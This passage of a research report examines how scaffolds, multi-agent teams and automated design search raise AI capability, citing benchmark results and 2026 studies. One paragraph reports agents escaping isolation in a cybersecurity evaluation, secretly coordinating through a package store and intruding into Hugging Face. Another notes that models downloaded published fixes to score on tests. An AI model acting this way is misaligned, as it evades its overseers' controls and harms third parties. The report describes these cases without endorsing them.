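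4. The model changes the line to subtract full dates. The scaffold checks the edited file automatically and reports an undefined name, which the model corrects.
5. The model runs the tests. One fails because the invoice page repeats the old calculation, so the model adds that page to its plan and fixes it too.
6. The conversation is now close to the longest text the model can take in. The scaffold replaces old tool results with short stubs and, if that isn't enough, summarises the earliest steps.
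7. All the tests pass, and the model gives its final answer. If it had kept repeating a failing command or reached the step limit, the scaffold would have stopped it.

Searching and reading the code let the model see what it contains instead of guessing. The tests catch a fix that only looks right, and the plan records which steps are unfinished. But the model still has to recognize that subtracting days of the month is a mistake, because no part of the scaffold does that.

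Fan and colleagues tested some of these parts separately by running four open models on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems from GitHub, and on 89 command-line tasks. With a context limit of 32,000 tokens and no trimming of old results, 79 percent of SWE-bench attempts ran out of space. Trimming eliminated these failures and raised the success rate by an average of 36 percentage points, but the gain was under 3 points with a limit of 128,000 tokens. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a similar benefit with a limit of about 20,000 tokens, where trimming old results and responding to stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Trimming therefore largely substitutes for a model that can take in more text.

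### Where the loop came from

In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a model to answer questions using a web browser and to cite its sources. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues got a 540-billion-parameter model to follow a loop of thoughts, actions and results without further training, by showing it one to six worked examples.

On questions that needed facts from several Wikipedia pages, the loop scored slightly lower than step-by-step reasoning without tools (27.4 against 29.4 percent). Invented facts or reasoning caused 56 percent of the failures without tools but none of the sampled failures with them. Useless search results caused 23 percent of the loop's failures. Faulty reasoning, including getting stuck in repetition, caused 47 percent, compared with 16 percent without tools. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024)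 later tested the method on a text game of household tasks. It attributes the success there to worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks, rather than to alternating thought with action.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a 6.7-billion-parameter model teach itself when to use tools. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and the researchers kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict:

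loss without the result − loss with the result ≥ threshold

For example, in a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, a calculator's answer of 0.29 helps the model predict "29%". The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the text with the useful calls left in.

| Test | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
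| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

With tools, Toolformer beat a model about 25 times its size on the first three tests but remained far behind it on trivia, where it relied on a simple search engine. Its result on factual statements is also less impressive than it looks, because its tool there was another language model trained to answer questions. Toolformer couldn't pass one tool's output to another or refine a search.

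Model size also affected the results. When Schick and colleagues repeated the training on smaller models, those with 124 and 355 million parameters gained little from most tools. The benefit appeared at about 775 million. When Yao and colleagues prompted models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, the loop was the worst of four methods, but it became the best after fine-tuning on 3,000 successful examples. Some training can apparently make up for a model's small size, as it did for the small mathematics model in DeepSeek's experiments.

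### Gains without retraining, and their price

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted published results like these into compute-equivalent gains, meaning the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Most of the methods they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Any fine-tuning usually used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Toolformer's gain was over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates, and WebGPT's was over 13 on a set of questions.

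These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Each figure also applies only to a particular kind of task. Their estimate for InstructGPT is over 3,900 for following instructions, but there was no gain on many other language tests. Extra training compute tends to help on a wider range of tasks.

Some of the methods also need far more compute for each answer. An agent called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test but used about 80 times as much compute per answer as the same model answering plainly. By the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with ten times the compute would use only about 3.2 times as much per answer. Each answer would then save 76.8 times the compute of a plain answer, but training the larger model would take an extra 9 times the original training compute. Dividing 9 by 76.8 gives about 0.12, so the larger model uses less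 compute overall once plain answers to the same questions would have used about 12 percent of the original training compute.

### Why the 2026 measurements disagree

Several 2026 studies compared scaffolds on the same models, and their headline results look contradictory. In the August 2026 essay *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed a public leaderboard with 18 models, many tested under more than one scaffold. The benchmark and the price of a run together explained about half of the variation in scores. Adding the scaffold to the analysis improved the fit more than adding the model did. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price, which they equate to roughly two years of progress in how efficiently models run.

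This finding is about value for money because the comparison adjusts for price. Stronger models usually cost more per token, so controlling for price also removes some of the difference between strong and weak models. The finding therefore doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models for the best achievable score.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, on long tasks and among models of similar strength, scores depend more on the scaffold than on the model. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, under a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent under Anthropic's own Claude Code. In their experiment with three models and three scaffolds, changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. But the scaffold looked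 more important partly because they had picked models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, and because their simplest scaffold had no trimming, retries or checks.

Switching between finished scaffolds changes scores much less. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper by Vats and Golev at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, compared three open-source scaffolds on two models and 50 tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly different from zero. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also tended to fail in its own ways with both models, such as sitting idle until time ran out.

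Most of these comparisons don't measure how much results vary by chance. Liu and Han (2026) did so in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in three popular scaffolds and repeating many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, as did rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26 percent. On a set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points for eight of twelve pairings.

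The scaffold OpenCode was an exception in both directions. It scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one model, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had been cut off at the length limit. With a different model and the harder tasks, it scored 14 points above a rival. Costs differed by less than 10 percent for some models and three- to fourfold for another. Token counts can exaggerate such differences, because an agent resends most of the same text at every step and providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

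Liu and Han also explain some of the larger score differences in earlier work. Scores from ten runs of the same setup can differ by up to 6 points, yet most studies ran each combination only once. In another study, the same scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one.

The studies are easier to reconcile if the gain depends mostly on how good the original scaffold was. Replacing a crude scaffold with a competent one can add many points, but switching between competent scaffolds mostly changes the cost. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) provides some support. It tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold on a fixed model and found that later releases used nearly twice as many tokens without a matching improvement in quality. Developers may already have found most of the easy gains, at least for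 coding.

### Weaker models with better scaffolds

If scaffolds can replace scaling, a weak model with a good scaffold should match a stronger model with a plain one. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports results for weaker and stronger models on command-line tasks, before and after the scaffold was improved automatically. *MoHA* (2026) reports the same comparison on long videos.

| Weaker and stronger model | Weaker, original scaffold | Weaker, improved scaffold | Stronger, original scaffold | Stronger, improved scaffold |
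|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex (command line) | 50.0 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5 (video) | 53.9 | 65.2 | 66.2 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.5 (video) | 22.8 | 51.1 | 66.2 | 77.3 |

With better scaffolds, GLM-5 and the larger Qwen model roughly caught up with a stronger model that had the original scaffold. But the stronger models improved with good scaffolds too. When both models in a comparison had one, GLM-5 trailed by 7 points, down from 22, and Qwen3.5-27B still trailed by 12. The scaffold also has to suit the model. The one that *MoHA* fitted to GPT-5.5 lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score from 53.9 to 50.4.

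Larger gaps between models are harder to close with a better scaffold. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, GPT-4o scored between 23.2 and 38.8 percent on software problems, depending on the scaffold. Under mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code that gives the model only a command line, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8 percent and the later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 percent. A better scaffold can apparently make up for a modest gap in ability, but on this test it has raised scores less than a year or two of model improvements has.

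### From one benchmark to general capability

Most scaffolds in Gundlach and colleagues' data were designed for a single benchmark, and the researchers acknowledge that some may be too closely fitted to it. If people have to choose a different scaffold for each kind of task, they supply part of the generality themselves. A general system would need one scaffold that works for every task or the ability to choose the right scaffold itself.

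There is some evidence that scaffold improvements carry over to other models and tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a scaffold tuned with GPT-5.4 on a sample of tasks. On tasks outside that sample, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.6 percent with this scaffold, a small gain over the 70.2 percent it scored with a basic command-line scaffold.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. A model with no access to files can hardly fix a bug in them, so any scaffold looks extremely valuable compared with none. Gundlach and colleagues used a general-purpose scaffold with tools as their baseline, and they note that many other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. A scaffold can therefore be essential for a task even if improving it would add little.

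Tools can also raise a score by supplying the answer. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71 percent of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network. Looking up an existing fix is useful in real work, but it doesn't show that the system could solve a new problem.

Memory is the biggest gap in this evidence. Keeping notes on a single software task doesn't test whether an agent could learn from weeks of experience, the ability that Hendrycks and colleagues find missing. Even within a task, adding a memory is not enough if the model doesn't use it when needed. The models in Fan and colleagues' experiments rarely used a tool for retrieving old results that the scaffold had removed. In more than half of the settings with this tool, no model called it, and it brought no gain in accuracy.

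### Whether later models absorb the scaffold

Some scaffold parts become unnecessary as models improve. In Fan and colleagues' experiments on SWE-bench Verified, an explicit plan raised the success rate of a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 13.6 to 25.2 percent. It also reduced the share of runs that ended before the model had edited anything from 69 to 28 percent. The 550-billion-parameter version did about as well without a plan as with one (67.8 against 65.8 percent), although planning cut its costs by 30 percent. Ready-made tools for reading and editing files raised the small model's success rate from 10.2 to 25.2 percent, but the large model did better with only a command line, at less than half the cost.

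Mistral's 128-billion-parameter model dropped from 68.6 to 45.4 percent without the ready-made tools, so size is not the whole explanation. Developers can also deliberately train the benefit of a scaffold into a model. *Harness-S* (2026) describes using several alternative scaffolds to find solutions that a model misses in its usual scaffold, then training the model to find them in the usual one. The gains remained when the model returned to that scaffold.

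*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that stronger models did not depend less on their scaffold, contrary to Starace's prediction. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 percent with a simple loop and 84 percent with a scaffold that assigned planning, acting and reviewing to separate roles. This 28-point gap was the largest for any of the five models, but it falls to 14 points if requests that failed for technical reasons count as wrong answers. The simple loop also had different tools. Starace had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and a planning scaffold may help much less when a model can already plan on its own.

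Zhang and colleagues also reject the idea that better models will make scaffolds unnecessary, noting that developers have redesigned their scaffolds rather than removed them. Both sides could be right about different parts of a scaffold. A model can learn to plan, check its work and do arithmetic, so the parts that supply those skills should lose value. But training can't teach a model what is in a file written this morning, or whether today's code passes its tests. That information has to come from outside the model, and a stronger model may make better use of it.

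### Training a model inside its own scaffold

Tests on a fixed model can underestimate a new scaffold because the model has never practised with it. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) separates the two effects:

performance = best possible with the scaffold − loss from the model's poor fit

Suppose a perfectly adapted model could score 80 with the old scaffold, but the current model loses 10 points through poor fit and scores 70. A new scaffold raises the best possible score to 82, but the current model loses 30 points with it and scores 52. If further training brings that loss below 12 points, the new scaffold becomes the better one. The paper reports this pattern in a real experiment, where a web agent at first performed worse with an interface for sending clicks in batches. After training with that interface, it performed better than the same model trained further with the old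 one.

Such training can make a model dependent on its scaffold. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested a 30-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained on runs in a scaffold called OpenHands. Training had raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 25.2 to 49.7 percent in OpenHands, but only from 14.0 to 20.4 percent in mini-SWE-agent. A second trained model fell to 8.4 percent in OpenCode because it wrote tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read.

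Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the dependence, since the original models' scores vary less between scaffolds. They do vary less in percentage points, but the difference is less clear as a proportion of each model's score. The original Qwen3-32B lost 72 percent of its score between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, a larger share than any of its three trained versions lost. *CoTrace* (2026) reports that most of the gain from training disappeared under an unfamiliar scaffold, but the tasks also changed, so the scaffold may not be the only cause.

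Gundlach and colleagues suggest that companies such as Anthropic could gain an advantage by improving a model and its scaffold together. In their data, Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code, although they say this doesn't prove that joint training was the reason. Liu and Han found no such advantage on their hard tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. The strongest models may be flexible enough to use any reasonable scaffold, at least for coding.

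Results from joint training are weaker evidence that better tools can make an unchanged model general, because the training changes the model's parameters and its compute must be counted. The amount of compute can be small, however. Thangarajah and colleagues trained a model on just 576 successfully completed tasks, all done in Claude Code, each with a plan written before the work began. The model then improved in other scaffolds it had not seen in training, which suggests that some of what it learned was a general habit of planning.

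## Groups of agents with complementary skills

An agent that lacks a tool or skill could get help from another agent instead of waiting for its developers to add it. If enough agents did this, the group might be general even though no member was. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this idea in December 2025 as the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

### What the hypothesis needs

The hypothesis rests on four premises:

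- **Agents specialise.** Tomašev and colleagues expect this because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs, and because a scaffold built for one field often makes an agent worse at others.
- **They can find and delegate to one another.** Shared protocols such as Agent2Agent are meant to make this routine.
- **Delegation is cheap enough.** If every connection between agents takes a lot of work to set up, the network stays sparse.
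- **Their skills together cover the tasks that people routinely do.**

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A splits up the job. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. They say the group can do financial analysis that no member could do alone.

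That depends on how the developers distributed the tools. If all four agents run on the same model, agent A could do the whole job if it were given the search engine, the document parser and the code interpreter. The example would be stronger if the skills were hard to transfer between agents, for instance because they came from different training or the work was too long for one agent's context.

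Tomašev and colleagues also propose a test for recognising patchwork AGI. A network passes if it routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that groups complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely linked agents form. They don't specify how much compute a member working alone should get, so a group could pass just by using more compute.

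The forerunner of this idea is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Tomašev and colleagues summarise his model of "Comprehensive AI Services" as the view that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating many services, each with a limited task, than from a single all-purpose agent. Drexler was writing about abilities beyond the human level, while the patchwork hypothesis is about reaching that level. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues also treat large groups of agents as a route to superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), but they list scaling as another route and expect that the two could run in parallel.

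### How a team can exceed its members

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give a formal model of when a team is better than the people or AI agents in it. In their main example, making a product takes both coding and writing. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills:

competence = 2 ÷ (1/c + 1/w)

where c is the team's average skill at coding and w its average skill at writing. A coder with skills of 9 and 1 has a competence of only 1.8, because the weak skill holds back the strong one. A writer with skills of 1 and 9 also scores 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5.

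The gain comes from assuming that coding and writing are complements, since the harmonic mean has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If competence were instead the plain average of the two skills, a coder alone would score 5 and adding writers would bring no benefit.

Team size matters too. Output per member is:

competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(k − 1)

where m is the number of members and k is their average skill at coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the team grows. The last term is the cost of keeping up with more colleagues. If k is below 1, this cost eventually wins, and output per member peaks at:

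m = 1.75 ÷ (1 − k) − 1

With k at 0.75, the best team size is six. A mixed team of six produces 13.8 per member, compared with 5.0 per member for a team of six coders. Merging two such mixed teams into one team of twelve lowers their total output from 165.3 to 158.9. With k at 0.95, the best size would be 34. With k above 1, there is no best size, because every additional member makes the others more productive.

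An agent that seems useless on its own can still help a team. Imas and colleagues add two coordinators, each with a skill of only 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination. A test of individual agents would rank the coordinators last, but adding them raises the best team size to seven, and two teams of seven produce 182.0 in total.

Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is a little "ad hoc", so the numbers only illustrate the argument. Identical copies can gain from dividing up the work, but in the model they can't make up for one another's weak skills, because the average of a thousand identical skill profiles is the same profile. A thousand copies of the coder still have a competence of 1.8.

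### Teams against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison of teams with single agents. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, with the same tools and prompts throughout. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate and a final step joins their outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members also communicate directly.

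The full study has 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarised an earlier version with 180 combinations in January. The table shows single agents' success rates and the relative change with two kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
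| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Software problems | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Decentralised teams did somewhat better on web research (+9.2 percent) and office tasks (+5.6 percent). Across all tasks and team types, the average change was −0.3 percent. The software and command-line results are rough because each combination had only 20 tasks.

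Whether a task splits into independent parts explains both the large gain and the large loss. Financial analysis does, so one agent could study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations. A single agent had to explore these in turn and covered less. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the only necessary step. Messages between the agents used up much of the budget they needed for reasoning.

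Teams also helped little once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks. Coordination takes roughly the same effort however good the agents are, but a strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix. The table fits this pattern only loosely, because centralised teams did no better than a single agent on the three tasks above the threshold, but they also did worse on command-line tasks, where the single agent's success rate was well below it.

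Kim and colleagues call this ceiling their most robust finding, which seems too strong. A single agent's success rate predicts how well any arrangement does, and that result passed their strictest statistical check. But a ceiling also requires the benefit of extra agents to shrink as that rate rises, and the evidence for this did not pass. If the ceiling is real, teams will add less on today's tests as models improve, although harder tasks could restore their advantage.

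Tasks that involve many tools can also be a problem for teams. With a fixed budget, each member has fewer tokens and may run out before using the tools properly. The office tasks, which have 16 tools, are a weak example, since all the teams that communicated came within 6 percent of the single agent.

### Errors that nobody checks

The most quoted result from Kim and colleagues is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Independent teams don't compare answers or vote, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the final output. In a centralised team, the orchestrator can detect that two results conflict or that an agent has left out an earlier fact. Omissions of this kind fell from 24.1 percent in independent teams to 8.3 percent in centralised ones.

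Kim and colleagues estimated the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 from the extra work that coordination failures caused in the agents' records, so the figures don't measure how much more often teams fail. Independent teams failed on 63.0 percent of tasks on average, about 1.2 times the 53.4 percent for single agents. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. The ranking still supports central checking, but the effect on results is far smaller than these figures suggest. The independent teams were also a weak form of teamwork, because even a simple vote might have removed some errors.

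### Did the teams have the same compute?

Kim and colleagues set out to give teams and single agents equal budgets, but the teams seem to have used more. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had 21.5 successes per thousand tokens, compared with 67.7 for single agents. This implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. Some of their gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra compute, which would also make their losses on planning look even worse.

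The study also hardly tests complementary skills, because the agents in a team mostly differed only in their assigned roles. Its financial task closely resembles the example from Tomašev and colleagues, but the single agent had all the tools and succeeded about a third of the time on its own. The team did better because it covered more of the problem.

In a small additional test on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed different models in 13 teams. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. But all these models were general-purpose, so their skills probably overlapped heavily. A better test of the patchwork hypothesis would combine agents with separate specialist training.

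### Whether agents can rely on one another

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle as long-lived peers with separate goals and no hierarchy. The financial report needs only the first kind of cooperation, while the open market of agents that Tomašev and colleagues also have in mind would need both.

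In July 2026, according to Imas and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation found a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and coordinated a 700-agent intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident supports the premise that agents can make contact and organise without anyone arranging it, but these agents organised around false beliefs about how the evaluation would grade them and neglected their assigned tasks.

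Delegation can also cost more than it saves. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns rises faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. On most of these tasks, a team cost more than a single agent for the same result, although the hypothesis assumes that specialists will be cheaper than a generalist.

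### Proofs by teams of copies

The most impressive results from teams of agents in 2026 came from copies of one model. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2). Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but a computer can check a proof only if someone writes out every step in a formal language. Dozens of agents did this in Lean in 11 days, proving about 30,300 intermediate theorems and writing 13 million lines of code.

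The agents' first attempts failed. They made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform built by Tianyi Peng and several collaborators. Peng is an Anthropic researcher who also has a group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia lab involved in the work, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

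Prove2Me records theorem statements and the dependencies between them in a graph. If theorem C depends on theorems A and B, one agent can prove A while another proves B and a third starts on C by assuming both are true. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so an agent can search for an existing result instead of proving it again. If an agent's context fills up, its replacement can use the graph to see what remains to be done. Lean checks every proof, so a mistake by one agent can't spread unnoticed to theorems that rely on its work.

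This is much closer to financial analysis than to Minecraft planning. The theorem breaks down into thousands of statements that agents can prove in parallel, and checking the proofs is easy and reliable. People also supplied much of the breakdown, since the agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof and Peng occasionally told them what to prioritise. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same work thinks the result shows only what formalisation can now do, not anything about mathematics itself.

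*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) reports that 1,000 agents reproduced the formal proof with a newer model, general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that formalising the proof took 30 hours, but doesn't say whether the 1,000 agents did it. If they did, the larger team, better model and different software could all have contributed to the speed.

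### More compute or a new arrangement

The Fermat proof involved both recombination and scaling. Prove2Me was a new component that gave the agents a shared record, and the same project had failed without it, which is fairly good evidence for recombination. However, Anthropic did not compare the two versions in a controlled experiment, and about 7 percent of the final proof's substantial lines came from the failed attempts. The increase from dozens of agents to 1,000 copies was mostly scaling.

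The work also took a lot of compute. The September team wrote about six billion tokens, which would cost about $240,000 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, not counting the text the agents read. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, one agent would need almost two years to write as much. Working in parallel therefore made the project practical, but the result doesn't show that the team could do something a single agent couldn't, because nobody has reported giving one agent Prove2Me, six billion tokens and as long as it needed.

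Indirect evidence suggests that teamwork itself adds a modest amount. Imas and colleagues cite findings that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. They also cite Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who attributes less than 10 percent of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents. That is one researcher's judgement, but his company runs thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems.

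Copies can still differ in what they are working on. An agent whose context is full of algebra is temporarily better placed to prove the next algebraic step than one that has been reading about geometry. The shared record also lets a group use more information than any single context can hold, though the arrangement adds no skill that the underlying model lacked.

Copies of the same model also share its blind spots. In the Fermat project, Lean would reject a false step even if every agent believed it. In a task with no reliable checker, such as judging a business plan, a thousand copies might all accept the same bad argument. Agents with different training would be more useful there, but the proofs provide no evidence about such teams.

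### Whether a collection of specialists is general

Some researchers would deny that a large network of specialists was intelligent, even if it covered most routine cognitive work. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less", by using a few compact ideas to solve many different problems. Their example is the inverse square law, which describes gravity, electrostatics and sound. They contrast this with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators", which gain new abilities only by adding more parts.

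In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that most human thinking would fail this standard. In a classic experiment, people read about a general who splits up an army so that small groups can reach a fortress along separate roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The solution is similar, since it involves aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. When the researchers hid the story in a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found this solution.

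Expertise is narrow too. Kilov cites studies in which neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases and expert accountants struggled more than novices to apply a new tax law. Experts look flexible because they have learned so many separate patterns. Kilov argues that if this counts as intelligence in people, then to be consistent we must also count an "archipelago of experts", a system of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles, as intelligent.

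The argument works well against a definition based on compact ideas. This report defines general capability by what a system can do, so an archipelago could qualify however it worked inside. But isolated modules with no shared way of representing problems might be unable to apply a useful comparison even when someone points it out. People often fail to notice such a comparison themselves, but they can apply it once they are told about it. In another version of the tumour experiment, the researchers told people to use the story as a hint, and all of them solved the problem.

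People can also retrain. A neurologist who moves to a heart clinic can learn the new work, but a group of agents with no heart specialist needs someone to build one. If developers have to build a new agent for every unfamiliar job, part of the group's generality comes from the developers, just as it does when people choose a different scaffold for each kind of task.

Someone or something also has to choose the right specialists and combine their work. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that this is what language models mainly lack. On this view, a model already contains an enormous store of patterns, and general intelligence needs another layer to select the relevant ones, check whether the reasoning supports the answer, keep track of earlier commitments and determine when to stop. Chang's experiments mostly concern causal judgement,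 so they are weak support for such a broad claim. The Fermat project fits the claim better, since its agents had plenty of mathematical skill from the start but failed until they had a reliable record of the project.

The coordinator may have to be quite general. In the financial report, agent A must understand the request, know what each specialist can do and recognise a poor result. If only a large general-purpose model can do this, the patchwork still depends on scaling. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence against this worry. In their mixed centralised teams, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. But even the weak orchestrators were general-purpose language models, and they were tested only on web research. A fairer test of the archipelago would use a wide range of tasks that nobody had in mind when choosing the specialists.

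## Machine search for new combinations

People chose both the components and the arrangement in nearly all the systems described so far. A program can also choose them, as in Arthur and Polak's simulation, which wired circuits together and kept the useful ones. Researchers now search for neural network designs and scaffolds in much the same way. This search requires compute, so a developer with more compute may find more new combinations.

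### The search loop and where compute enters

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) gives the loop in a few lines of pseudocode: select some earlier designs, generate a new one, evaluate it, add it to the archive with its score, and repeat.

| Part | What it does | Where compute goes |
|---|---|---|
| Library | Holds the available components, such as layer types, prompts or tools | Little, unless the components are themselves trained models |
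| Generator | Proposes a new combination | Almost none for random changes, much more if a language model writes them |
| Test | Scores the proposal | Often the largest cost, since it can mean training a network or running an agent on many tasks |
| Archive | Keeps scored designs as material for later proposals | Little, though a generator that reads more of the archive costs more to run |

### Evolving a better transformer

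*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes a search for a translation network better than the transformer. Each candidate had 14 blocks, and the search could vary each block's inputs, layer types, normalisation and several other settings. This allowed about 7.3 × 10¹¹⁵ designs before constraints reduced the number.

The generator was simple. It drew 30 designs at random from a population of 100, picked the best as a parent and changed each of its settings with a probability of 2.5 percent. The new design then replaced a weak member of the population.

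Testing the candidates took the most computation. Fully training one transformer took about 10 hours on a single chip, and So and colleagues found no quicker task that predicted the result well enough. They therefore trained every candidate briefly and gave more training only to those that beat the average. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates failed the first comparison with the average. The search still used 979 million training steps, equivalent to about 3,300 full training runs.

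The table compares the winning design with the original on English–German translation.

| Parameters in the original | Original transformer (BLEU) | Evolved Transformer (BLEU) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 21.3 | 22.0 | 0.7 |
| 61 million | 27.7 | 28.2 | 0.5 |
| 125 million | 28.5 | 28.9 | 0.4 |
| 210 million | 28.8 | 29.0 | 0.2 |

The evolved design's lead in BLEU shrinks as the models grow, but its advantage in compute does not. It matched the 61-million-parameter original with 71 percent of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.4, and slightly beat the 210-million-parameter original with 55 percent, a gain of about 1.8. BLEU rises slowly at the larger sizes, so a small difference in score there corresponds to a large difference in compute. Both gains are rough because they depend on differences of about 0.1 BLEU, no more than the variation between runs.

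The design also transferred to other languages. It gained 0.6 BLEU on both French and Czech at the smaller of two sizes, but only 0.1 at the larger.

The search depended heavily on human work. In a trial with 6,000 candidates, a search that started from the transformer reached a perplexity of 4.50, better than the transformer's 4.75. A search that started from random designs reached only 5.23. The most helpful single change seemed to be adding a fourth decoder block, which makes the network deeper and so counts as scaling, though the search had to shrink other parts to stay within its parameter limit.

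The choice of component library can matter more than the search method. *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) cites a case in which random search in a well-designed space found networks that beat the best ones found by evolution.

### Language models as generators

A language model that has read about earlier designs can propose changes that are more likely to work than random ones. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had GPT-4 write new scaffolds as Python programs, which they tested with the cheaper GPT-3.5. The search could in principle produce any program. Its archive of designs started with hand-designed methods, such as reasoning step by step or having several models debate.

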